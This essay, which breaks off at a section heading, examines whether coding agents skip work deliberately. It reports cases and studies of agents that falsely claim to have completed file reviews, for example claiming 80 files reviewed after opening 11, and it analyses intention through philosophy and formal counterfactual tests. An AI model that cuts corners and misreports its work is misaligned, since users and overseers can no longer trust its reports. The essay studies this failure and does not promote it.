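# What it would mean for a language model to cut corners deliberately

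## Skipped work, false completion reports and how a model is trained

Language models are programs that learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers now connect them to tools that let them open and edit files and run commands, and the combination is called an agent. A user gives the agent a task, leaves it to work and comes back to a report. Some of these reports describe work the agent never did, and users often conclude that the model skipped it on purpose.

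Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports a case that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described to Fortune in July 2026. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check 80 files one by one, point out any problems and fix those it could. Claude Code announced that it had finished all 80 and delivered a full report on them. The user then checked and found that it had opened 11.

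The story is second-hand and has no log of the run, and Nolan does not name the model version. Even "opened" is somewhat ambiguous, since an agent can search 80 files with a single command and see a few lines of each. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied similar behaviour under controlled conditions in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models review jobs on collections of 100 to 519 files and recorded every tool call. A file counted as touched if the model received even one line that occurs nowhere else in the collection, whether through a direct read, a search or a helper agent. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that had read less than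 a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

Those percentages do not apply to everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler collections did not reliably bring out the behaviour. Logs of real sessions are better evidence about ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) and found that breakdowns of all kinds became rarer over time, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 work reports against the records behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). Many of those claims involved something other than skipped work, such as a wrong count or a bad guess about the cause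 of a bug. Anthropic writes that a newer Claude model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

### When skipped work counts as corner-cutting

From here on, corner-cutting means leaving out work that the task requires and that the model could have done, while treating the task as finished. The 80-file case, as Russell told it, meets all of these conditions. The user asked for each file. The agent opened 11 of them, so it very likely could have opened more, but it reported the job as done.

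Many complaints about lazy models don't meet all the conditions for deliberate corner-cutting. The easiest to set aside are cases where the model could not have done the work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) disabled every tool that would have let an agent read a local file, then tested whether it would admit that it could not carry out the instruction. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes claimed to have finished impossible tasks, including one that asked it to modify code that did not exist. A false report is a serious fault in either setting, but it isn't corner-cutting, because the model had no work it could skip.

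Some instructions leave the amount of work open. "Have a look at this folder" can reasonably mean a spot check. Smyth and colleagues partly allow for this by counting a file as touched if the agent read even one line of it. But a one-page brief on the security of a billing service, one of their five jobs, may not require looking at all 100 files. That doubt doesn't affect their count of explicit false claims, because an agent that claims to have read a file it never saw has misdescribed its own work, whatever the task required. Whether it also cut a corner depends on what the user asked for, and Russell's user had not left the amount of work open.

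A case also falls outside the definition if the model openly says that work remains undone. Sherry's *ChatGPT Is Showing Signs of Laziness* describes a user in late 2023 who asked for a spreadsheet of 15 entries with eight columns each. ChatGPT filled in a single entry, called the full job "quite lengthy" and invited the user to complete the rest from the template. TechRadar's *Coding AI tells developer to write it himself* describes a 2025 case in which the coding assistant Cursor produced some 750 to 800 lines for a racing game and then told the developer to write the remaining logic himself. Both systems left out work they were apparently able to do, but they didn't present the task as finished, so neither user was misled about what had been done. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, 19.6% of the incomplete runs ended with an admission of this kind.

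Limits from outside the model are harder to interpret. A model can take in only so much text at once, its context window, and developers can also cap how much it writes. If a run stops at one of these limits, the missing work is evidence of the limit, not of corner-cutting. Smyth and colleagues ruled out the context window by measuring their collections. The largest would have filled 76% of the smallest window among the eight commercial models they tested, and each of the others 27% or less. But a provider can also change a model's behaviour without imposing a hard limit. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and called the tool lazy. Anthropic, according to Nolan, blamed a range of programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. That seems different from a cap, because pressure to be concise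 changes what a model tends to do but still leaves it able to open the files. The pressure therefore explains the corner-cutting but doesn't show that none took place.

Skipped work also differs from botched work. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, and it delivered the change to the right one only after the user questioned the report. The report was false, but the agent had attempted the delivery, so it would be hard to call this a shortcut. An agent that loses count, leaves 69 files unread and announces that it has finished does meet the definition of corner-cutting, which covers behaviour regardless of what the model knew or wanted.

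### Tokens, episodes and rewards

Asking what a model knew or wanted requires a rough idea of what it does at each step and how it learned to do it.

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. The smallest collection in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, the 100 files of the billing service, came to 17,381 tokens, which would be about 13,000 words if it were ordinary prose. Providers charge by the token. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. OpenAI does not show users these reasoning tokens as part of the answer, but charges for them as output.

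At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the whole text so far. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a rule that turns any text so far into probabilities for the next move. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the standard notation, π(*a* | *x*), for the probability that the policy assigns to the next token *a* given the text so far *x*. To open a file, the model writes a command as tokens, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the file's contents to the text.

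An episode, or rollout, is one run on one task, from the first instruction to the last output. In Russell's case, the episode began with the user's instructions, included everything the agent then did, such as opening 11 files, and ended with the report. Because each step involves a random draw, the same model with the same instructions may open every file in one episode and only a handful in the next. This is why Smyth and colleagues ran each job 20 times per model, and why a single anecdote shows little about how often a model behaves that way.

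The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that determine the strength of the connections inside its network. Developers set them in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first, pretraining, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever it makes mistakes. A language model's task at this stage is to predict the next token. The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world but is still a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large model fresh from pretraining that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training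 answered the question in two sentences and stopped.

The further training usually starts with example dialogues, which the model learns to imitate token by token. Reinforcement learning comes next and works differently. The model produces whole answers or whole episodes of its own, and a grader assigns each a score, the reward. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the code, a person, or another model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. An algorithm then shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the simplest scheme the reward arrives only at the end of the episode, and the change in the weights θ follows this rule:

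Δθ ∝ Σₜ (R − V(xₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | xₜ)

R is the final reward, V(xₜ) is an estimate of the reward expected from step t onwards, and the last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the token aₜ more likely. The tokens in an episode become more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. The same R enters the sum for every token, so neither the command that opened a particular file nor the sentence claiming that all 80 were done has a reward of its own.

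So what training reinforces depends heavily on what the grader can see. Suppose a model in training gets the 80-file task twice. In one episode it opens every file and writes a report, and in the other it opens 11 and writes the same report. A grader that reads only the report will give both the same score, say 0.9 where the expected score was 0.6, and training will reinforce both. If the reward also includes a length penalty, which lowers the score of longer outputs, the shorter episode may score higher. A grader that checks the log of opened files would tell the two apart.

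Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", meaning that it stands in for what the developers want and can diverge from it. Human graders' preferences can diverge from it too. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human reviewers favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough. Singhal added that developers who then pushed models to be brief, to hold down costs, could go so far that the models did less than users had asked. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded the agents they tested for appearing to complete tasks. This would plausibly explain their results, but they did not test it.

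Using the finished model does not change its weights. While Claude Code worked through the user's files, no grader was scoring its work to update those weights. Its behavior after the eleventh file came from the policy that training had produced and the text that had accumulated in its context by then.

### What "it did it deliberately" could mean

Users and developers disagree about whether models do such things deliberately. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that when users accused Claude of sabotaging their tasks, Anthropic denied any intent and attributed the cases to errors or excessive caution. The two sides may be disputing different claims, because "deliberately" can mean several things.

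Someone who says that Claude Code deliberately skipped the 69 files it never opened may mean that it chose to skip them during the run. On this reading, the model at some point compared going on to the next file with writing the report, and chose to write the report.

The same person may mean that the model knew it hadn't opened every file. Unless the software had trimmed the earlier text, the record of which files the agent had opened was available when it wrote that all 80 were done. But this doesn't prove that the model knew, because a record can be in the text without influencing the sentence the model is writing.

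Or the accusation may be that the model had a motive for leaving the files unread, which was to save something. People usually say it was saving tokens, but it could equally have been saving steps or time.

People rarely separate knowledge, choice and purpose when judging a human colleague, because someone who skips 69 files and claims otherwise has usually decided to, is aware of it and has something to gain. A model can have one of these without the others. Imagine one that correctly notes in its chain of thought that 69 of 80 files are unread, then writes the usual closing report because in training such reports nearly always came at about that point. It knew the files were unread, but it didn't compare options or try to save anything. Imagine another that weighs whether to continue, stops after 11 files to save tokens, and has lost track of how many it read by the time it writes the report.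 It chose to stop early for a purpose, but its claim that all 80 were done was a mistake.

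## What makes an action deliberate

Knowledge, choice and purpose don't always occur together in people either. Suppose an auditor has 80 client files to check by the end of the day. She reads 11 of them and signs a report saying that she reviewed all 80. The report and the 69 unread files aren't enough to show whether she did this deliberately, and philosophers disagree about what would be.

### Choice, reasons and plans

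In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats deliberate choice as only one part of voluntary action. Children and animals act voluntarily without choosing, and so does an adult who acts on the spur of the moment. Choice comes at the end of deliberation, which Aristotle describes as a search for means. A doctor, for example, takes for granted that he should heal. He asks what would bring that about, looks for the easiest and best way if there are several, and works back until he reaches something he can do himself. Aristotle therefore defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our power".

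An auditor who wants to be home by six might consider reading faster, asking a colleague to take half the files, or leaving most of them closed, and decide to leave them closed because that is easiest. In Aristotle's sense, she has chosen to skip them. If she instead gets bored after the eleventh file and stops without weighing any options, she has skipped the rest voluntarily but not by choice. The same is true if she had resolved to read all 80 and then gave in to tiredness, since Aristotle holds that people who lack self-control act on desire and against their choice. He calls actions involuntary only when people act under compulsion or through ignorance, as when a guard locks the auditor out of the file room at noon or, probably, when she wrongly believes that a colleague has read the other 69.

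Requiring that a deliberate action be thought over first is too strict for most complaints about skipped work. If an auditor left some records unchecked, the client would hardly accept the defence that the auditor hadn't thought it over.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed a test in 1957 that also covers the bored auditor. In Anscombe's *Intention*, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in a certain sense. O'Brien's *Actions and questions* quotes her definition of that sense as the one in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. A person can reject the question by saying that she wasn't aware of doing the thing. Anscombe adds, in a passage reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, that this answer may be a lie and isn't always plausible, for instance from a man who is sawing a plank. The bored auditor knows that she is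 shutting the folder and can answer that she wants to be done with it, so she acts intentionally even though she never pondered.

Whether the auditor did something deliberately depends on how one describes what she did. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* uses the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father. Similarly, if one of the closed folders contains a forged invoice, the auditor intentionally left that folder closed but didn't intentionally let a forgery through, because she didn't know it was there.

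Asking "Why?" repeatedly shows how the descriptions of an action are connected. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he pumps water because he is replenishing the house supply. The auditor closes the folder to finish the audit, and she finishes the audit now, with 69 files left, to be home by six. Her last answer gives the intention with which she closed the folder. People who say that a model skipped files to save tokens already know what it left out, and are likewise proposing an answer to the last "Why?".

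But there may be several answers. Perhaps the auditor wants to be home by six and also fears that a thorough search will turn up a mistake she made last year. From her point of view, both would be good reasons to leave the folders closed. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that the reason for which a person acts is the one that causes the action. If fear alone caused the auditor to skip the files, she didn't skip them to save time, even though she wanted the time and knew she would get it.

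According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson counted as an action whatever an agent does that is intentional under some description. His own best-known counterexample shows that a desire and a belief can cause someone to do something without making it intentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) retell it in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. A climber is holding a companion on a rope and knows that he could save himself by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that his grip fails. His desire and his belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Likewise, the idea of skipping the files might so alarm our auditor that her hand jerks and submits the half-finished report. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson never thought he could say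 in general what that way is.

He also came to see that his account didn't handle intentions about the future well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book, so there is no action for a reason to cause. Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, built his theory around such cases and treated intentions as parts of plans. In his theory, an intention settles whether to do something, and the person moves on to working out how. Intentions, unlike desires, also have to be consistent with one another. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of someone in London who may want to fly to both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow but can't intend to do both.

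An auditor who plans to skip files behaves differently from the bored one if we watch her for long enough. At noon she decides to stop after the eleventh file. She books an early train, doesn't reconsider when the twelfth folder arrives, and spends the next half hour wording the report so that nobody asks about the rest. These steps only make sense given her decision at noon, whereas the bored auditor had no intention to skip anything until she shut the folder. Both acted intentionally by Anscombe's test, and we could tell that the planner had decided in advance only from what she did before and after the omission.

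### What she wanted and what she merely expected

If the auditor skips 69 files, she has the evening free, any errors in those files go undetected, and the client believes that someone has looked for them. She may have foreseen all of these results but wanted only the free evening.

Criminal law has had to decide how to treat results that people foresee but don't want. Ashton takes a standard example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Lawyers say he has direct intent to get the money and oblique intent towards the deaths. In England, oblique intent can be enough for murder if the jury is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this. The Model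 Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, treats the two separately, as acting purposely and acting knowingly.

People intend the means they use to reach a goal, but not necessarily the side effects. In a 1960 English case, a man who wanted to expose corruption bribed a mayor, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official despite that aim. For the auditor, this distinction matters most for the false report. If she had written that 69 files were outstanding, her manager would have sent her back to read them. She needed the manager to believe the false sentence so that she could keep her evening free, so she intended that belief. The undetected errors were a side effect, since they did nothing for her and she would have been just as happy, or happier, if there had been none.

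A person can intend an unlikely result. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he barely expects to hit his target. If he does kill the target, the law treats the death as intended, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity.

### A test for what an agent intended

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defined the phrase "in order to" mathematically. Their agent has beliefs about how each of its options would turn out and a utility function, which scores each complete outcome by how good it is from the agent's point of view. The agent intended an act if it performed the act, had at least one other option, and expected none of the others to turn out better. This definition doesn't require the agent to have thought the choice over.

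To find out whether it also intended a particular result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask what the agent would have done if it were going to get that result anyway. If some other act would then have been at least as good, the agent was acting for the sake of the result. In symbols, an agent that does *a* intends to affect *O* if there is a set of results *O*′, containing *O*, such that

E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of E[u(a′, O′ ← O′ₐ)]

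and no smaller set will do. The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it did. REF(*a*), the reference set, holds the alternatives under comparison. The arrow sets the results in *O*′ to the values they would have had under *a*, so the right side is what the agent would expect from its best alternative if those results came for free. The demand for the smallest set keeps out results that made no difference to the agent's preference.

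Suppose an agent can either do the full work on a set of files or skip most of it. The quality of the full work is worth 1.0 to the agent. Skipping lowers that value by 0.2 and saves effort worth 0.3.

u(skip) = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1

u(full) = 1.0 + 0 = 1.0

The agent skips. If it got the saving either way, full work would be worth 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3, compared with 1.1 for skipping, and the agent would do the full work. So it skipped in order to save effort. If quality were going to be 0.8 either way, full work would be worth only 0.8, and the agent would still skip. So the lower quality was a side effect of skipping, not the reason for it.

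A second agent doesn't care about effort. Its job includes fixing the problems it finds, and every fix might break an automated test whose result the user will see. It estimates the chance of a failed test at 30% if it does the full work and zero if it skips it, and it counts a failed test as a loss of 1.

u(skip) = 0.8

u(full) = 1.0 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7

This agent also skips, and prefers skipping by the same 0.1. But giving it the saving whether or not it skips doesn't change its choice, because full work is still worth 0.7. If someone guarantees that the test will pass, the value of full work rises to 1.0 and the agent does it, which shows that it had skipped in order to pass the test.

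Nobody could tell these two agents apart by watching a single run, because both leave the same files unread and save the same amount of effort. Saved effort is therefore weak evidence that an agent skipped the files in order to save it.

An agent may also have both motives, in which case the simple question gives the wrong answer. The table shows the value of each option to an agent that cares about effort, one that worries about the test, and one that does both.

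| | Cares about effort | Worries about the test | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Full work | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Full work, saving guaranteed | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Full work, pass guaranteed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full work, both guaranteed | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The agent with both motives keeps skipping if it gets only the saving or only the pass, but stops if it gets both. Someone who offered them one at a time would wrongly conclude that it cared about neither. The definition therefore allows a larger set *O*′ containing the result in question. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Louis, who wants two people dead and bombs the table where they are having lunch. He would have planted the bomb even if one of them had been sure to survive, but he still intended to kill both.

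The definition also works sensibly for means. Suppose we list "the files stay unread" as a separate result that causes both the saving and the loss of quality. If the files were going to stay unread whatever the first agent did, the agent would end up with 1.1 either way and have no reason to skip them. By the inequality, it therefore intended the files to stay unread as a means of saving effort, but it didn't intend the lower quality.

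### From utilities to behaviour

To identify which result the agent intended, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the condition that it must be the best of those the agent thinks its act could produce. For example, a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, he didn't intend the death.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) shows that this step gives the wrong result. In one example, an algorithm recommends videos and gains utility when its user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm the most utility, but it can't cause this. The older definition gets intention backwards here, because under it the algorithm intends the user to "watch" when he is asleep but not when he is awake and the recommendations are holding his attention.

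Their repair is to fix a result only in those circumstances where the agent's choice made the difference. They also compare whole policies instead of single acts. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes a result if, for some alternative policy π̂,

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y ← Y_π in W]

where *Y* is a set of results that includes the one in question and *W* specifies the circumstances in which to fix them, and neither can be any smaller. If the client withdraws 20 of the auditor's files at lunchtime, she saves the effort of reading those as well. But she would have saved it whatever she decided, so she didn't intend that part of the saving.

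Both versions require someone to know the agent's utilities. Ward and colleagues offer another that requires only its behaviour. Let Γ stand for how a system adapts, so that Γ(*M*) is the policy it follows in environment *M*. The system behaviourally intends a result if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y ← Y_π in W)

which means that it does something different once the result is fixed. They prove that this agrees with the utility-based definition for an agent that finds the best policy in every altered environment and abandons its fallback policy only for a strict gain.

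Ward and colleagues then tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help. In another exchange, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, then "banana".

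These illustrations use only a handful of prompts, so they don't show how often the pattern holds. The banana exchange is more convincing because the apple serves as a control. Mentioning any fruit might have interfered with the model's hints, but mentioning an apple didn't. The ambulance example has no such control, and the ambulance also changes what medical advice would be sensible.

None of these definitions has a place for results that an agent foresees and doesn't want. On each of them, the man with the bomb didn't intend the passengers to die. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, fills the gap. If an agent does *a* intending result *o*, it obliquely intends a separate result *o*\* when either

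P(o\* | a) > C or P(o\* | a, o) > C

where *C* is a threshold close to certainty. The second condition covers plans that will probably fail. If a bomb has a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will most likely live, but they are sure to die if the plan works. An auditor who gives herself a one-in-ten chance of getting her report past the manager is in a similar position towards the client, who will certainly rely on unread files if she succeeds.

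In the worked example, the agent that skipped to save effort obliquely intended the lower quality, as long as it saw the loss coming. Ashton's formula contains no utilities, only what the agent believed. It therefore suits an accusation like "it knew my files hadn't been checked" much better than "it did this to save tokens". (Whether leaving something undone counts as an act in the first place is a separate puzzle, though the law generally holds people responsible for omissions where they had a duty to act.)

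Ashton is less careful about direct intent. His legal definition lets an observer infer that an agent aimed at a result if it had an alternative that was less likely to produce it. He defends this by saying that courts already do it, since they can't look inside the accused's head. But our agent could have avoided the loss of quality by doing the full work, so by this definition it aimed at the loss as well as the saving. That may be acceptable for deciding whom to punish, but it doesn't help us find out why the agent skipped work.

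### What the test takes for granted

The calculation assigned 0.3 to the effort, but we aren't given that number for a real person or model. Ashton objects that real agents may not maximise anything consistently and that their utilities may be impossible to find out. He also points out that the definition needs values for situations that could never occur, such as an insurance payout with no explosion. The worked example also needs such a value, for reading every file with only the effort of reading 11.

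An experimenter can avoid this oddity by taking the saving away instead of guaranteeing it, which has the same effect because the example adds its values together. If the auditor must sit at her desk until six whatever she does, skipping is worth 0.8 to her and full work 1.0, so she reads the files. This is much easier to arrange than a refund of effort. The two methods could give different results if the values interact, for instance if an agent cares about saving effort only when it is short of time.

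The behavioural definition avoids utilities but is too broad. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that any system that adapts when its environment changes may count as having intent under it. A thermostat switches off the boiler when sunshine warms the room, but hardly anyone would say it intends to heat the house. Psychologists who study animal learning use a stricter criterion for goal-directed action, which also requires that the animal stop when the result loses its value.

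With a language model, it can even be unclear whether the behaviour changed, because outputs vary from one run to the next. Ward and colleagues count an answer as different if its meaning is different. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a more cautious method, designed for autonomous systems, that gives a recorded run an "intention quotient" and a separate score for agency. If the agency score is too low, or the quotient falls between two thresholds, the method withholds a verdict, generates a set number of similar scenarios and averages the scores over all of them. It may still end without an answer. This seems a better way to judge skipped work than a yes or no from one pair of prompts.

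What an agent intends depends as much on which alternatives the action is compared with as on the agent's utilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. The philosophical paper *Contrastive Intentions* argues that all intention is a relation between an agent, an action and an alternative.

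When we compared skipping with the full work, our file-checking agent intended to save effort. We can also compare skipping with refusing the job, which produces no quality and saves slightly more effort, say 0.35. If the saving of 0.3 were guaranteed, refusing would be worth only 0.3, far below the 1.1 for skipping, so the agent would still skip. If the quality of 0.8 were guaranteed, refusing would be worth 1.15, so the agent would refuse. The same act was therefore intended to save effort relative to the full work, and to deliver passable work relative to refusing. For corner-cutting, the full work is the natural comparison because it is what the user asked for, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow what is expected to serve as the default.

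The agent could also have skipped the files and admitted it. That report would have taken about as many tokens as the false one and avoided just as much reading, so a wish to save tokens can't by itself explain why the agent made the false claim.

We can usually list a human auditor's realistic options. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that this is hard for language models, because their actions are implicit in the text they write and don't come from a fixed menu. After the eleventh file, a model might read another, search the remaining 69 for a keyword, ask the user a question or write one of countless reports. Someone has to group these into options before the test can begin.

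People can disagree even about whether an agent had any alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Davidson's climber had none by the time his hand opened, so he didn't intend to let go. That verdict is right, but they can reach it only because they already know that his grip failed. Someone who saw only the companion fall would have to find out whether the climber let go or lost his grip before listing his alternatives.

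Finally, the test depends on what the agent believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he becomes agitated, loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't kill his uncle intentionally. An observer who assumes that he recognised the pedestrian will wrongly conclude that he did.

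Ward and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4. When they asked it to translate a French text containing instructions for making C-4, an explosive, it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, a naive reading of the definition implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was until it read the added sentence. Or it may have understood all along, and the sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. Telling a model that tokens are free could have a similar unintended effect. If the model then reads all 80 files, it may have stopped trying to save tokens, or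 it may have taken the remark as a hint that the user wants a thorough job.

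## Whether a trained model can have intentions

Both explanations assume that the model has aims or can work out someone else's. Philosophers disagree about whether a trained model can do either, partly because they disagree about what it takes for anything, including a person, to have an intention.

### Intentions as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set the least demanding standard for having intentions. He observed that we predict other people by assuming that they have certain beliefs and desires and working out what it would be rational for them to do, a strategy he called the intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he adds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behaviour. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system that we can predict in this way qualifies,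 "whatever its innards". On this view, a language model has intentions if we predict it well by supposing that it has them.

On this view, saying that Claude Code skipped 69 files deliberately means that we predict its behaviour best by assuming it believed the files were unread and preferred finishing to reading them. This assumption has to predict better than simpler ones, such as that Claude Code always writes a closing report after about a dozen files. Both fit the 80-file case, but they lead to different predictions if the user mentions at the start that a second program will compare the report with the log of opened files. Claude Code should then read more files if it skips them because it expects not to be caught, but not if it simply stops after about a dozen.

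The obvious objection is that far too many things pass this test. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which behaves as if it believes that the apartment has a certain layout and wants to cover all of it. If behaving this way is enough to have an intention, then having one is hardly a reason to blame a model.

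*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives a stricter version of the view, in which the behaviour has to be complex enough that beliefs and desires are the best explanation of it. The vacuum cleaner's map and steering rule explain its path at least as well as any desire would. Coding agents are harder to explain that way, because they split a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and change the plan when something fails. Dennett also denied that such patterns exist only in the observer's mind. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes his comparison between a Martian, who charts the physical paths of everything involved, and an Earthling, who predicts the outcome from what people believe and want. The physical route to the outcome is so complicated that the Earthling's correct prediction would be inexplicable to anyone who didn't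 know how to predict from beliefs and desires.

A more serious problem for language models is that small changes in wording can change what they do. If Claude Code read all 80 files when the user wrote "please check each file" but only 11 without the "please", we couldn't predict both results from a simple preference. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each session may produce a separate agent with its own goals, in which case the accusation against Claude Code applies only to that run. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs. The conduct would then be deliberate, but the motive would be different, since a model that reports 80 finished files to please the user isn't trying to save time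 or effort.

### States inside the model

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for the view that a system has whatever wants help us predict it, "whatever its innards". The machine holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. We could predict its behavior by supposing that it wants to keep the conversation going, yet it only looks things up. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that real language models aren't like this, because they can memorize only so much and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But that difference is a fact about their innards, and philosophers in the tradition of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think such facts decide whether a system has intentions.

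These philosophers hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing and plays the right part in producing the system's behaviour. Millière and Buckner's two main conditions for representation are that the state carries information about the thing and that the system uses that information. The state must also be able to misrepresent the thing. When a frog's fly-detecting cells respond to a bee, this is a mistake only if the cells are for detecting flies, and evolution determines what they are for. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can likewise determine what a model's internal states are for, since it favours weights that reduce errors.

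Their main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5, D6, C3. Nobody gave it the rules or described the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that takes the model's internal activity as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%.

This doesn't show that the model used the information. A powerful probe could have recovered the list of moves from the model's activity and computed the board from them. So the researchers altered the activity that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predictions for the next move changed to fit the altered board.

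The 80-file case raises the same difficulty, because a probe could probably recover the number 11 whether or not the model was using it. On the representational view, Claude Code skipped the files deliberately if one internal state represented them as unread, another represented finishing as the goal, and the two together produced the closing report. If altering either state changed whether the model stopped, that would be evidence for this explanation.

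If the model's internal state represented all 80 files as read, that would count against the false report being deliberate. Millière and Buckner describe a way to check for this kind of mistake in grammar. When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can look for an internal state that marks the subject as plural, correct it and see whether the model writes the right verb. If correcting the internal file count stopped the false report, the report was probably a mistake.

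A critic can accept all of this and still deny that the model intends anything, because a model can represent a board without wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein largely agree, finding strong evidence that models represent the world but inconclusive evidence about their goals. Users set a coding agent's goals, each session starts afresh, and training may have left the model with competing tendencies rather than the more settled desires a person has. Corner-cutting makes it more important to ask where a model's goals come from. Russell's user asked for all 80 files, so any goal of finishing early didn't come from the user. Unless it came from the developer's instructions, it came from training, and it may be only one of those competing tendencies.

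Probes can also mislead. Millière and Buckner report that when Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained to recognise true statements, the probes did worse than chance on negations of those statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that often accompanies truth. A probe for "file not yet read" could fail in the same way.

Supporters of the representational view can reply that researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, which nobody can do with an auditor, so better methods may settle what present ones can't. Researchers at Anthropic have found something that looks like an intention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, writes poetry, features for possible rhyming words become active before it starts the line that will end with one of them. This is planning over a single line of verse, and it doesn't show that a model can form a plan to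 leave 69 files unread and keep to it.

### The intention of a character

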